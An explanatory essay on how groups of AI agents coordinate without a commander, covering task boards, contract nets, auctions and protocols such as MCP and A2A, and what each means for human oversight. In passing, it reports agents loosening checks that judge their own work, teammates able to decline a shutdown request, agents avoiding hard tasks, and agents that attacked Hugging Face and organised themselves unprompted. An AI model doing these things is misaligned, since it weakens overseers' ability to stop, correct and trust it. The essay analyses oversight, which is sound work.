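# How groups of AI agents organise themselves without a commander, and what that means for human oversight

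## What does it mean for AI agents to be organised by protocol rather than by command?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Most agents today are running copies of a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a cycle in which the harness sends the model a history of the work so far, the model picks the next operation, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the history. Two agents running on the same model can do quite different jobs because their instructions or tools differ.

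Several agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, whether or not anyone designed them as a group. The term is decades older than language models, and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) warns that many systems now called multi-agent may lack the autonomy and social interaction that earlier researchers meant by it. A script that passes each model's answer to the next model in a fixed order gives no agent a choice about what to do, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a workflow.

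Any group of agents needs a way to settle who does what. In a command hierarchy, orders pass down and reports pass up a chain that ends in one person or office. An agent that assigns work to others is a coordinator, whether a designer gave it that role or the role arose within the group. In a peer organisation, no agent has standing authority over the others, and the agents rely on a protocol, a shared set of rules for what they may send one another, in what order, and what each message commits them to. A protocol can be as simple as "whoever writes its name beside a task owns the task", or more elaborate, like an auction for tasks or a standard message format.

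Command and protocol differ in where an agent's obligation comes from. A commanded agent takes on a task because someone above it said so, whereas an agent following a protocol takes it on because it has done something, such as claiming the task, that creates a duty under rules that apply to every agent. Commanders use protocols too, since an order needs a format and a recipient that treats it as binding.

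A group's topology is the pattern of who can communicate with whom. In a star, every message passes through one hub; in a chain, each agent talks only to its neighbours; in a full mesh, any agent can talk to any other. Five agents need four links in a star and ten in a full mesh, while thirty agents need 29 and 435. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) gives this kind of communication overhead as one motive for hierarchy. Topology does not determine who is in charge, however, because all the agents in a full mesh may still obey one agent.

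### One software fix, organised twice

Suppose that an online shop adds the wrong sales tax to some orders, and that a developer hands the fault to five agents.

With a coordinator, the developer describes the fault to one agent, which divides the job into four pieces: reproduce the fault, repair the code, test the repair, review the result. It gives each piece, with a short brief, to a different agent, and these four agents don't communicate with each other. The agent that reproduces the fault reports that the tax is wrong only when a customer enters a discount code after the delivery address. The coordinator passes this to the agent that repairs the code, then sends the repair to the tester. A test fails because refunds are now wrong too. The coordinator returns the repair with an instruction to fix refunds, sends the second version through testing and review, and tells the developer that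 the job is done.

Hunt and colleagues call this the dominant pattern and compare it to a program calling a function. The parent agent is usually suspended while the child works, and anything the child learned but left out of its answer is lost. Reid and colleagues point out that the workers generally cannot see the whole task, so a coordinator that divides it badly misleads all of them.

Agents can make the same repair using a shared board that they all read and write to. The developer posts the fault there with a few rules: an agent claims a task by writing its name on it, each task has one owner at a time, results go under the task, and a repair goes live only after the tests pass and an agent other than its author approves it. One agent claims the task of reproducing the fault and posts what it finds about discount codes. Another reads the post and claims the repair. A third notices that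 refunds run through the same code and adds a task for them without being told to. The remaining two claim the tests and the review. The repair goes live once the tests pass and the reviewer posts an approval, and the developer finds out by looking at the board.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes a larger, real case. He set 16 copies of the company's model, Claude, to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. The agents had no coordinator and no other channel for messages. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code.

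The agents got stuck when they first tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was one giant task instead of the hundreds of small ones they had worked on earlier. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got them moving again with a new test program that gave each agent different files to handle. A human had in effect divided up the work without sending the agents an order.

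### Five questions inside "centralised or decentralised"

The labels "centralised" and "decentralised", which people tend to apply to such groups, combine at least five questions: who sets the goal, who assigns the tasks, who holds the information, who can veto a piece of work, and who can stop the work altogether. The compiler team was centralised in that one human set its goal, but its task assignment was decentralised.

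Moore partly makes this distinction by separating the flow of information from control. A strongly centralised system may depend on reports from below, and a decentralised one may broadcast the same information to everyone. But Moore's category of control still combines the powers to assign, refuse and halt, which oversight has to keep distinct. A shared board can be used in either kind of system, and much depends on who may write on it. Moore cites the blackboard, an older name for such a shared store of information, as a classic top-down device, because higher-level modules write plans on it and lower-level agents follow them. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), by contrast, agents claim work from a queue and correct one another's findings in a common record.

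Agents can have separate goals even when one organisation controls everything else. Reid and colleagues describe a company that controls the deployment of a personnel agent, a finance agent and an IT agent. Each has its own standing task, and the three have to work out their conflicts over shared resources.

*Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) describes a case of dispersed tasks with a central veto at Socket, the software-security company where both work. It studies about 30 agents that maintain a tool for applying security patches. A timer starts each agent. It reads the project's pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults, does its work and exits. No agent gives orders, and the agents found most of their own work, filing 95% of the 704 new issues. People kept the power of approval, and a second person signed off 534 of the 541 changes that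 went in. However, one reviewer approved 502 changes without once asking for a revision, and Jiang and Lysenko themselves question how effective the reviews were, so the veto may have provided little real oversight.

The general design drawn from this case adds a manager agent, which the group at Socket did not have, and a stop switch that agents must check before every write. People control the switch, but it works only if every agent checks it.

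Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, compare two teams that differed mainly in whether the manager had a veto. Both teams wrote business reports about 43 laptops, with the same five roles (researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager), the same tools and models, and the same shared board. In the hierarchical team, the manager could reject a colleague's output and require that agent to revise it, at most twice per report. In the flat team, the manager passed work along a fixed sequence and could only comment. The teams also differed in how much the manager reviewed. The manager with the veto read the whole board after every step, while the flat team's manager read only the latest output. Still, the experiment shows that a designer can add or remove a veto without changing the roles or the board.

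*MiniCorp* (2026) gives every role in a firm of agents the same business data but the authority to propose only certain types of decision. The framework also allows a role that approves other agents' proposals but can take no action of its own.

Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, combines command and protocol in another way. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, an Anthropic manual, describes an experimental feature in which one session leads several others. The lead has few of a commander's powers. It hands out tasks, or teammates claim them from a shared list. Teammates do not receive the lead's conversation history. Requests for permission to act go to the user, but a teammate's plan is approved automatically in the lead's session without the lead reviewing it. If the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate can refuse and explain why, whereas the user can stop any teammate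 with a keystroke.

| Group | Who sets the goal | Who assigns tasks | Who holds the information | Who can veto | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's compiler team | One human | Each agent claims its own | All agents read one code store | Automated tests | The human who runs the loop |
| Jiang and Lysenko's maintenance agents | Humans write standing objectives | Each agent picks its own | All agents read GitHub | Human approvers and automated checks | Human operators |
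| Hierarchical team of Agachan and colleagues | The researchers | Fixed order, unless the manager sends work back | All agents share one board | The manager | The manager, or the critic by approving the draft |
| Flat team of Agachan and colleagues | The researchers | Fixed order | All agents share one board | Nobody in the team | Nobody in the team |
| Claude Code team, as Anthropic describes it | The user | The lead, or teammates by claiming | Each agent has its own context, plus a shared task list | The user, through permission prompts | The user; the lead can only ask |

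*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) proposes dividing these powers deliberately. Humans alone would set the mission and values, the system could propose metrics and audit rules for humans to approve, and agents would run the details of coordination themselves. The group at Socket is a good argument for keeping that approval step. Agents there wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the automated checks that judge their own work. Seven of those changes loosened a check, and humans reviewed them.

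### What human oversight consists of

Human oversight is people's ability to observe a system, understand it, redirect it, stop it, and assign responsibility for what it does. A chain of command helps people do each of these.

Observing a group means seeing what its agents are doing and have done. In a chain of command, reports arrive in one place. In the centralised systems that *InconLens* (2026) covers, the orchestrator, or coordinator, keeps a global view of progress, and its messages amount to a summary of the whole system's state. A person can then follow one log instead of five, but the summary also leaves information out. Moore notes that leaders lose sight of conditions on the ground when too little information reaches them, and that too much can overwhelm them.

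Understanding a group of agents takes more than observing it, because a person has to grasp why the group is doing what it does and where that leads. In a chain of command, the coordinator holds the whole plan and can explain it, so the developer can ask why refunds have become part of the job. Full records are no substitute for that explanation. Hunt and colleagues, whose company runs a shared board for agents, reviewed 16 real delegations and found three failures, all of which the board listed as done. Someone who had read every entry would have wrongly concluded that those three had succeeded.

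People redirect a group when they change its goal or method while the work is under way. In a chain of command, they can do this by instructing the agent at the top, because every agent below must comply. For example, the developer can tell the coordinator to leave refunds alone, and the coordinator's instructions bind the other agents. Moore counts this way of bringing in human intent among the benefits of hierarchy. A veto is a narrow kind of redirection because it rejects a single piece of work.

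Stopping means halting one agent or all of them. A chain of command provides an authority whose order to halt binds everyone below, and a list of who is below. Both depend on obedience, which a Claude Code lead does not have because its teammates may decline to shut down. Even a teammate that agrees may take a while to stop, as Anthropic warns that teammates finish their current request or tool call first.

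Finally, someone has to answer for the outcome. A chain of command leaves a record of who gave the order, who accepted it and who should have checked. That record has to lead to a person or an organisation, because a court cannot fine a coordinator agent. Hunt and colleagues observe that when agents only message one another, there is no lasting record of each agent's obligations. This makes it harder for a human to audit several days of work.

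Other arrangements can provide some of this too. In the shared-board version of the tax repair, the developer can read everything the agents posted, which may be more than a coordinator would have passed on. But no agent knows the whole plan and can explain it, and the developer has no list of agents to halt unless the rules require one.

### One operator or many

Every group so far has had a single operator. Reid and colleagues call such a setting governed, meaning that one organisation controls how all the agents are configured and deployed, so it can impose common rules and limit access. In an open network, the agents belong to different companies or individuals. They may share no protocol, and they may have conflicting goals or even be adversaries.

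Suppose the tax fault is in code that another company publishes and maintains with its own agents. The shop's five agents can report the fault and argue for a repair. The shop's developer can stop only those five agents, and neither company sees both sets of records.

Whether a network is open has little to do with whether it has a coordinator. Carlini's agents were peers in a governed group, and a company could run a lead agent that hires strangers' agents over the internet. The newsletter Understanding AI raises the worry that strangers' agents could trick agents trained to collaborate into acting against their own users. Hunt and colleagues propose that agents from different vendors meet on a durable board, though they have such a product to promote.

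Current products often put a lead agent in charge. *InconLens* describes centralised systems as among the most widely used. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, began with agents of equal status that shared a file. It switched to separate planners and workers after these agents avoided difficult tasks.

In 2025, OpenAI was still presenting multi-agent systems as strict architectures with a formal hierarchy, as Understanding AI recounts. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, has since said in interviews that it sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to reach objectives together. These agents create their own structures to suit the task, which may well include coordinators that no person appointed. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, split into teams unprompted.

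## How do agents coordinate when nobody gives orders?

When nobody hands out the work, the agents have to match tasks to workers themselves. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) called this the connection problem. An agent with a task needs to find a capable agent that is free, and a free agent needs to find a suitable task. Agents can solve the problem by negotiating, by following prices, or by reading what others have posted on a shared board. Two other methods can help a group agree: conventions that spread from agent to agent, and consensus algorithms, which computers use to settle on one shared value. Agents that use these methods still need a way to share out tasks.

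### Announce, bid, award, report

Smith simulated a network of computers, or nodes, that tracked vehicle traffic over a wide area. Some nodes had sensors but little processing power, while others could process signals but had no sensors. They shared no memory, and no node had enough information to map the traffic alone.

Suppose a processing node needs signals from its area. It broadcasts a task announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid must include, and a deadline. In Smith's example, only nodes with sensors in the same area can bid, and they must state their position and list their sensors. A sensor node that receives several announcements ranks them by distance and bids on the nearest just before the deadline. The processing node then picks bidders that cover its area with a good mix of sensors, and sends each an award that specifies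 which sensors to use. The chosen nodes do the work and send back reports.

Smith calls the node that announces a task the manager and the node that wins it the contractor, but these roles last for only one contract. A contractor can split its task, announce the pieces and become the manager of whichever nodes win them. This forms small chains of command that dissolve when the work is done. If a manager terminates a contract, the contractor drops the task and everything it has subcontracted. But a node joins a chain by bidding, or by accepting a direct offer that it is free to refuse, and no manager has authority over all the contracts.

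Smith favoured the design largely for its speed and reliability. No single node becomes a bottleneck, and if a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. An earlier bidding system had notarised its contracts centrally, but Smith dropped this to save messages and keep the negotiation distributed. As a result, a person who wanted to know which nodes were working for which across the whole network would have to query every manager.

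The contract net can also divide the work badly when every node follows the rules. Suppose that two agents, X and Y, can each take one of two tasks, at these costs:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 2 | 3 |
| Agent Y | 3 | 9 |

The manager of task A announces first. X bids 2, Y bids 3, and X wins with the lower bid. Then the manager of task B announces. Under Smith's rules only idle nodes bid, so the only bid comes from Y, at 9, and the total is 11. Announcing B first would have given B to X and A to Y, for a total of 6, but neither manager had any reason to prefer that order.

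No participant can see that the group has wasted 5. X never told anyone that it could do B for 3, Y knows only its own costs, and each manager gave its task to the lowest bidder. Smith added an option for managers to demand an immediate answer from every node, so the manager of B could have learned that X was eligible but busy, though not X's cost. A person who read every message afterwards would find two correct awards and no sign of a problem.

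### Auctions and prices

An auction can find the cheaper division without collecting all four costs in one place. Suppose each task pays 4, and each agent asks for the task that would earn it the most after costs. Both ask for A, because X would make 2 on A and only 1 on B, while Y would lose money on B. Nobody wants B, so the auctioneer raises the payment for B. Once B pays 6, X would make 3 on it and switches. Y gets A, and the total cost is 6. The auctioneer gives no orders and learns only which task each agent wants at each price.

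X learns from the rising payment that B is hard to fill, which it didn't know in the contract net. But the auction relies on agents asking for what they really want. X could keep asking for A until B pays 9, then switch and make 6 instead of 3. The work would be divided the same way, but whoever pays would pay more, and the auctioneer could not tell whether X was holding out or had higher costs.

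Agents with separate owners raise a similar problem for the contract net. In the 1990s, researchers used a version of it to let the dispatch centres of different transport companies share out vehicle routes. Smith made bids binding, but his protocol has no penalty for a contractor that drops a task. A selfish agent could win as many tasks as possible and then do only the profitable ones. A later extension therefore made contractors pay a preset penalty to get out of a contract.

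### Shared boards and traces

Bids and awards pass between particular agents. With a shared board, agents can coordinate without knowing who else is there.

The classic example is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Its specialist programs all read from and wrote to one shared data store, called a blackboard. One program posted guesses about the syllables in a recording. Another watched for syllables and posted words they might form, and a third looked for words that made a plausible phrase. A guess gained support when guesses at other levels fitted it. The programs never called one another, so the researchers could add or remove one without rewriting the rest. However, a central scheduler chose which program ran next.

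Some animals coordinate through traces they leave in their environment. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy for this in 1959 while studying how termites build. A termite responds to the state of the nest in front of it, and its own work changes what the next termite finds. Similarly, an ant that has found food marks its path home with scent, and other ants follow the scent and add to it. Ants complete a short path faster, so that path collects more scent in the same time, while the scent on less used paths evaporates.

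A failing test can be this kind of trace for coding agents. It prompts any agent that comes across it to work on a fix, although nobody posted it as a request. But the test doesn't show whether another agent is already working on it. When Carlini's compiler team had trouble with the Linux kernel, all 16 agents worked on the same failure at once. Agents also need a sign that a job is taken, such as a name on a shared board.

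Names on a board don't evaporate the way ant trails do, so if an agent claims the tax repair and then crashes, its name stays on the task and the others leave it alone. Smith put a deadline on every announcement, and a board similarly needs claims to lapse unless their owners renew them. Reinforcement can also go wrong. In some experiments, ants kept using a long path because they had found it before a shorter one opened. Agents could do the same with a mistaken diagnosis if each one takes the amount of work already built on it as a sign that it is correct.

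### What a message commits its sender to

A bid or a claim coordinates a group only if the agents agree on what it means. In the early 1990s, researchers in a programme funded by the US Defense Department designed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) for this purpose. Every KQML message has a label that states what the sender is doing, such as asking, telling, subscribing to updates or advertising a skill. The labels draw on an idea from the philosophy of language, that a message can be an action as well as a description. Someone who says "I promise", for example, is making a promise.

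KQML's labels were loosely defined at first, so two programs could treat the same message differently. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that began work in 1996, tried to be more exact. Its Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL, defines messages by what the sender believes and intends. To "inform" another agent that a repair passed its tests, the sender must believe that the repair passed, intend the other agent to believe it too, and not think that the other agent already has a view on whether it passed. FIPA also published a standard version of the contract net, with labelled messages for the call for proposals, the proposal, the acceptance and the result.

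Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in 1998 that nobody can check from outside whether an agent follows such definitions. An inspector can read the message and see from the test results that the repair failed. But the agent broke FIPA's rule only if it lied, and it may have been mistaken. To find out, the inspector would have to look inside the agent, which the company that built it may not allow. Some agents may not have beliefs at all, and people still dispute whether language models do.

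Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. In the form that he and others later developed, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition and an outcome. A software supplier's agent (the debtor) might commit to an online shop (the creditor) that if the shop sends a faulty order by noon, the agent will deliver a repair that passes the shop's tests by five o'clock. Anyone with the messages and the test results can check whether both sides did this. If the shop sent the order on time but no working repair arrived by five, the supplier's agent broke its commitment, whatever it believed or intended. Later messages can cancel the commitment, release the debtor or pass the duty to another agent, and these are recorded too.

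Commitments seem to me a much better basis for oversight than private beliefs, but an observer can check a commitment only if its outcome is observable. "Passes the shop's tests" is easy to check, whereas "is well written" is open to argument. Somebody also has to record whether commitments are kept, and recording a broken commitment does not enforce it.

### The standards that agents use now

The standards that have spread with language models specify less about what messages mean. They mostly define how to make a request and return a result.

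The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to its tools. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a host is an application that uses a language model, a client is a connector inside the host, and a server offers tools and information. For example, a shop could set up a server with a tool for looking up orders. An agent finds the tool on the server's list, calls it by name with an order number, and gets the order's details. The server doesn't need goals of its own and usually isn't an agent.

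The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Earlier versions required a client and server to open a session before doing anything else. Now each request carries everything needed to handle it, so any copy of the server can answer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server has to keep track of something between calls, it gives the model a reference to pass back next time.

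Two other changes could help people keep control. The name of the tool now appears in the header of each web request, so a gateway between the agents and the servers can block a tool without reading the rest of the message. A server can also pause mid-call and return a result marked "input required" to get a confirmation or a missing detail from the user. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, welcomed this as a way to check with the user before a tool creates a paid project or runs a query that deletes data. The people who write the tool still have to decide when it needs the user's input.

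Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents, including agents from different companies. Google launched it in April 2025 and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August, and the first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

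*A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. The foundation hosts A2A, and the figure does not show how much these organisations use it. Among its examples of real use, the foundation says Huawei has adopted A2A so that Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, can hand long tasks to agents inside apps.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is a smaller open-source project for agents that don't share a company or platform. Agents identify themselves with decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on one central registry. Two agents can also agree in ordinary language on a message format, then switch to it. This makes it easier for agents that haven't dealt with each other before to start communicating, but they still have to work out a joint plan themselves.

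### One A2A task from start to finish

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a protocol designed to let agents work together using the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without having to reveal their plans, memory or tools.

In the online shop example, suppose the tax fault is in code that a supplier maintains. The shop's agent first fetches the agent card for the supplier's agent, a public file at a standard address on the supplier's website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to send requests and how to log in. A digital signature can show that nobody has tampered with the card, but the shop still has to decide whether it trusts the supplier. The shop's agent finds a suitable skill and sends a message to report that the tax is wrong when a customer enters a discount code after the delivery address.

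The supplier's agent could answer a simple question straight away. For a repair, it creates a task with its own identifier, which starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". The shop's agent can check the task's state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address to receive them, but it can't see how the work is done. Ghumare (2026) points out in the developer guide *A2A v1.0* that the supplier's agent may well be calling tools through MCP while it works, and that A2A does not describe those calls.

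Suppose the supplier's agent needs to know whether the shop applies discounts before or after tax. It changes the task's state to "input required" and asks. The shop's agent can pass the question to the developer or answer it itself. The supplier may not be able to tell which happened, because each A2A message has one of two roles, "user" or "agent", and an agent can also write as the user.

A different state, "authorisation required", is for work that needs a credential or a human's approval, such as access to the shop's order records. Ghumare explains that if the shop's agent is doing a task for another agent, it can put that task into the same state and pass the request up. A request can travel back through several agents this way until it reaches a person. The credential should go by a separate channel, since every agent along the chain could read it in the messages. Changing the state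 does not by itself grant permission, and agents must not assume that a credential obtained during one interruption covers later messages.

When the repair is ready, the supplier's agent attaches it to the task and marks the task as "completed". A task can also end as failed, cancelled or rejected, and it accepts no more messages after it ends. The shop can ask to cancel the task before then, but the specification does not guarantee success, because the agent may not support stopping at that stage of the work. Smith's termination message was much stronger, since it ended the contract and all its subcontracts.

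### What these standards leave open

Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, defines a "completed" task as one that has finished successfully. But the agent that did the work is the one that marks it completed. A2A has no step in which the shop accepts or disputes the result, and if the repair turns out to be wrong, the shop has to open a new task.

An A2A task closely resembles one of Singh's commitments. It has a debtor (the supplier's agent), a creditor (the shop's agent) and a public record of its progress. But it has no standard way to state the outcome the debtor owes. The terms are in the text of the messages, and the status "working" does not commit the supplier's agent to a repair by five o'clock. Two companies could agree to include deadlines and tests in a structured form, and A2A would carry them, but neither could expect a third company's agent to understand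 them.

Skills are defined just as loosely. A card describes each skill with a name, some tags and a few examples, so the shop's agent has to judge whether "tax support" includes repairing code. There is also no standard registry where it could look for alternatives. Ghumare notes both gaps. In Smith's network, by contrast, a manager could specify exactly what a bidder needed, but only because all the nodes shared a language written by one designer.

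It is also hard to see what a group of agents is doing together. Suppose the supplier's agent hands the tax tables to a third company, whose agent hands the testing to a fourth. Each agent can list the tasks it has permission to see, and related tasks can carry a common label, but the shop may see only the first task in the chain. That task's state would be "working" whether the other companies were making progress or waiting for one another. Ghumare adds that builders complain that requests crossing from A2A into MCP are hard to trace, because each layer keeps separate records. Anyone who wanted to follow the whole chain would have to collect records from all four companies.

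Plans can also conflict without any agent breaking the protocol. One shop may ask the supplier to round tax on each item, while another asks for rounding on the whole order. Both requests are valid, and both tasks can reach "completed" even if the second repair undoes the first. The supplier's agent may notice and reject one of them, but A2A has no rule for choosing between the shops. The A2A specification lists negotiation among its goals, but only over whether to exchange text, files or structured data. Agents could run a contract net or an auction through A2A messages if someone first got them to agree on its rules.

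### The Ripple Effect Protocol

*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the missing coordination as a layer above messaging. The researchers, from MIT, Cisco and a group called Project Iceberg, argue that agents that exchange only decisions and reasons can get stuck in endless loops, for example by handing a task back and forth while each waits for the other to confirm. Their protocol, REP, requires each agent to send its decision with a "sensitivity", a short statement of how that decision would change if conditions changed.

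The earlier example with X and Y shows why this might help. X's sensitivity would show that taking B instead of A raises its cost by 1, and Y's would show that taking A instead of B lowers its cost by 6. Anyone who reads both can see that a swap would save 5, which nobody in the contract net could see.

REP works in rounds. Each agent collects its neighbours' latest decisions and sensitivities, then makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity. The protocol combines the sensitivities from the neighbours and uses them to adjust a few settings that guide the agent's next decision, such as how much stock to aim for. For agent i in round t, the rule is:

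θᵢ(t+1) = θᵢ(t) + Agg(sⱼ(t), for every neighbour j)

θ stands for the settings, s for a sensitivity, and Agg for the method of combining sensitivities. If the sensitivities are numbers, Agg can be an average. If they are sentences, a language model turns them into an adjustment. When the whole group has to settle on one value, such as a price, REP adds a step that takes the median of all the agents' values, so that a few extreme ones cannot skew the result. That step needs values from the entire group, so REP does not reach group decisions through conversations between neighbours alone.

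Chopra and colleagues tested REP in three simulations against a baseline in which agents shared their decisions and explained them in free text. In the Beer Game, a standard supply-chain exercise, a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and manufacturer each order stock from the next firm up, and small changes in demand tend to grow into large swings along the chain. Customer demand doubled in the fourth of 20 rounds. REP cut the total cost by 41.8%, from $7,300 with the baseline to $4,251, and orders settled within three to four rounds instead of ten or more. Sensitivities expressed in words did somewhat better than numerical ones, which led to a total cost of $4,680.

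In the second simulation, 12 fishing companies shared the same waters for eight seasons. REP improved the measure of sustainability by 25.2% and the health of the fish population by 28.9%, and the companies avoided the 2.5% loss they made under the baseline. The fish stock still collapsed under REP, although it stayed above the critical level for two seasons longer, so the paper's description of the result as a win for everyone is too generous.

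In the third simulation, 20 agents had to agree on a time and price for a trip to the cinema. With REP, between 70% and 75% of them agreed. This took four rounds when every agent could talk to every other, and nine when 60% of the links were missing. With the baseline, no more than 35% agreed, even with all the links in place. Agents using REP still reached agreement as the group grew to 200, while those using the baseline failed to in groups larger than 20.

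These differences are large, but the test was narrow. Each configuration had only three to five trials, and all the agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Newer models may coordinate better through ordinary messages, which would shrink REP's advantage. The paper also labels its baseline "A2A", but the baseline agents only exchanged decisions and reasons, without the A2A standard's cards and tasks, so the results provide little evidence about that standard.

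Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were also cooperative and acted in sync, and they leave dishonest agents to future work. That omission matters a good deal for an open network, because a sensitivity is a claim about what an agent would do, and REP has no way to check it. One fishing company in the paper offers to keep its fleet small if the others do the same. The offer has a condition and an outcome, like a public commitment, but the protocol would not penalise a company that sent out more boats anyway.

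## Why do people need command hierarchies, and do the reasons apply to AI agents?

Human organisations use bids, prices and shared boards too, yet nearly every company, army and government also has managers. The usual explanations start from human limits. People can attend to only a few others at a time, each knows only part of what the work requires, and few managers have time to check every decision they are entitled to make. AI agents have somewhat different limits, so some of these reasons may not apply to them.

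### Limited attention

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) described people as processing information more in series than in parallel. A person can give a speech to thousands but can hold only one conversation at a time, and most roles also involve time-consuming duties.

Consider 1,200 workers, roughly the number of OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident. If everyone deals directly with everyone else, each of the n workers has n − 1 links. Every link joins two people, so the total is:

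n(n − 1)/2 = 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400

A hierarchy needs far fewer connections. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. With a span of seven, 1,200 workers need 202 managers in four levels, with 172 at the lowest level, then 25, then four, then one at the top. A shared board needs no managers and only 1,200 connections, one per worker.

The board looks cheapest on this count, but reading takes more time than connecting. Suppose that everyone writes one report a day:

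| Arrangement | Managers | Links | Reports each person receives per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mesh | 0 | 719,400 | 1,199 |
| Tree with a span of seven | 202 | 1,401 | At most 7 from below |
| Shared board | 0 | 1,200 | 1,199, unless something filters them |

At two minutes per report, reading the whole board would take 40 hours a day. A manager in the tree would need at most 14 minutes, because each one reads up to seven reports and condenses them into one. But a message between workers in distant branches may have to pass through seven managers.

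Condensing reports does little harm if the details matter mainly inside each team. Simon called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behaviour in the long run. His example is a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. The cubicles in a room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. Similarly, a director may need only one report per team.

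Simon also argued that complex things form faster when they are made of stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. One has to start the watch again whenever the phone rings. The other builds sub-assemblies of about ten pieces and has to redo only the one in hand. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of interruption as each piece is added, the first watchmaker would take about 4,000 times as long as the second.

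Neither of Simon's arguments requires a boss. He used "hierarchy" for any system of parts within parts, including books and crystals, and "formal hierarchy" for systems of bosses and subordinates. Even in companies, he wrote, the formal hierarchy exists only on paper, because people also deal with one another outside the lines of authority. His arguments support dividing work into loosely linked parts, and a board of well-separated tasks can do that as well as a chain of command.

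Some work is harder to divide into separate parts. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that small differences can have large effects in non-linear systems, making it hard to separate one part's influence from another's. In the online shop, fixing the tax on discounted orders broke refunds. If separate teams had handled discounts and refunds, a report that discounts now worked would not have helped the refunds team.

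### Rare expertise

Garicano (2000) argues in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* that production workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the others to specialists, because finding the right person for every problem takes time and effort. In slides from a later talk, Garicano (2025) gives the example of junior doctors who refer difficult cases to senior ones, and describes hierarchies as reflecting knowledge, not power.

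A simple version of the model shows how this affects the span of control. Suppose that a problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a worker with knowledge z can solve every problem up to difficulty z. The worker passes up a share 1 − z of the problems. If helping with one of these takes a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem, one expert can support this many workers:

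n = 1 / [h(1 − z)]

With h = 0.2, an expert can support ten workers who solve half of their problems alone, or 25 who solve 80%. An expert can therefore support more workers if they know more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024), a working paper by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, contains the same result and cites several studies that found such knowledge hierarchies in practice.

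But an expert can answer questions without the power to give orders. A family doctor who refers a patient to a surgeon, for example, does not work for the surgeon. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) shows that the same pattern of work and earnings can arise through firms or through markets for consulting and referrals.

### The right to decide and actual control

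Managers often have powers that they can't use well. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project, and neither knows at first what each project would yield. The superior finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks her favourite. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might choose something worse on her own. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of cases. Before the cost of her own effort, the superior can expect a profit of:

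EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose a manager is informed about the projects 5% of the time and her subordinate 90%. The subordinate then has real authority in 85.5% of cases. If the manager can expect the subordinate's favourite project to earn her 80% of the profit from her own favourite, she gets 73% of that profit on average. If she can expect only 30%, her average falls to 31%. She rarely uses her veto, so the outcome depends mostly on how well the subordinate's aims match hers.

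Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when their managers are overloaded, supervise many people or face urgent decisions. The reviewer at Socket who never asked for a revision had formal authority over the agents' changes, but the agents may well have had the real authority.

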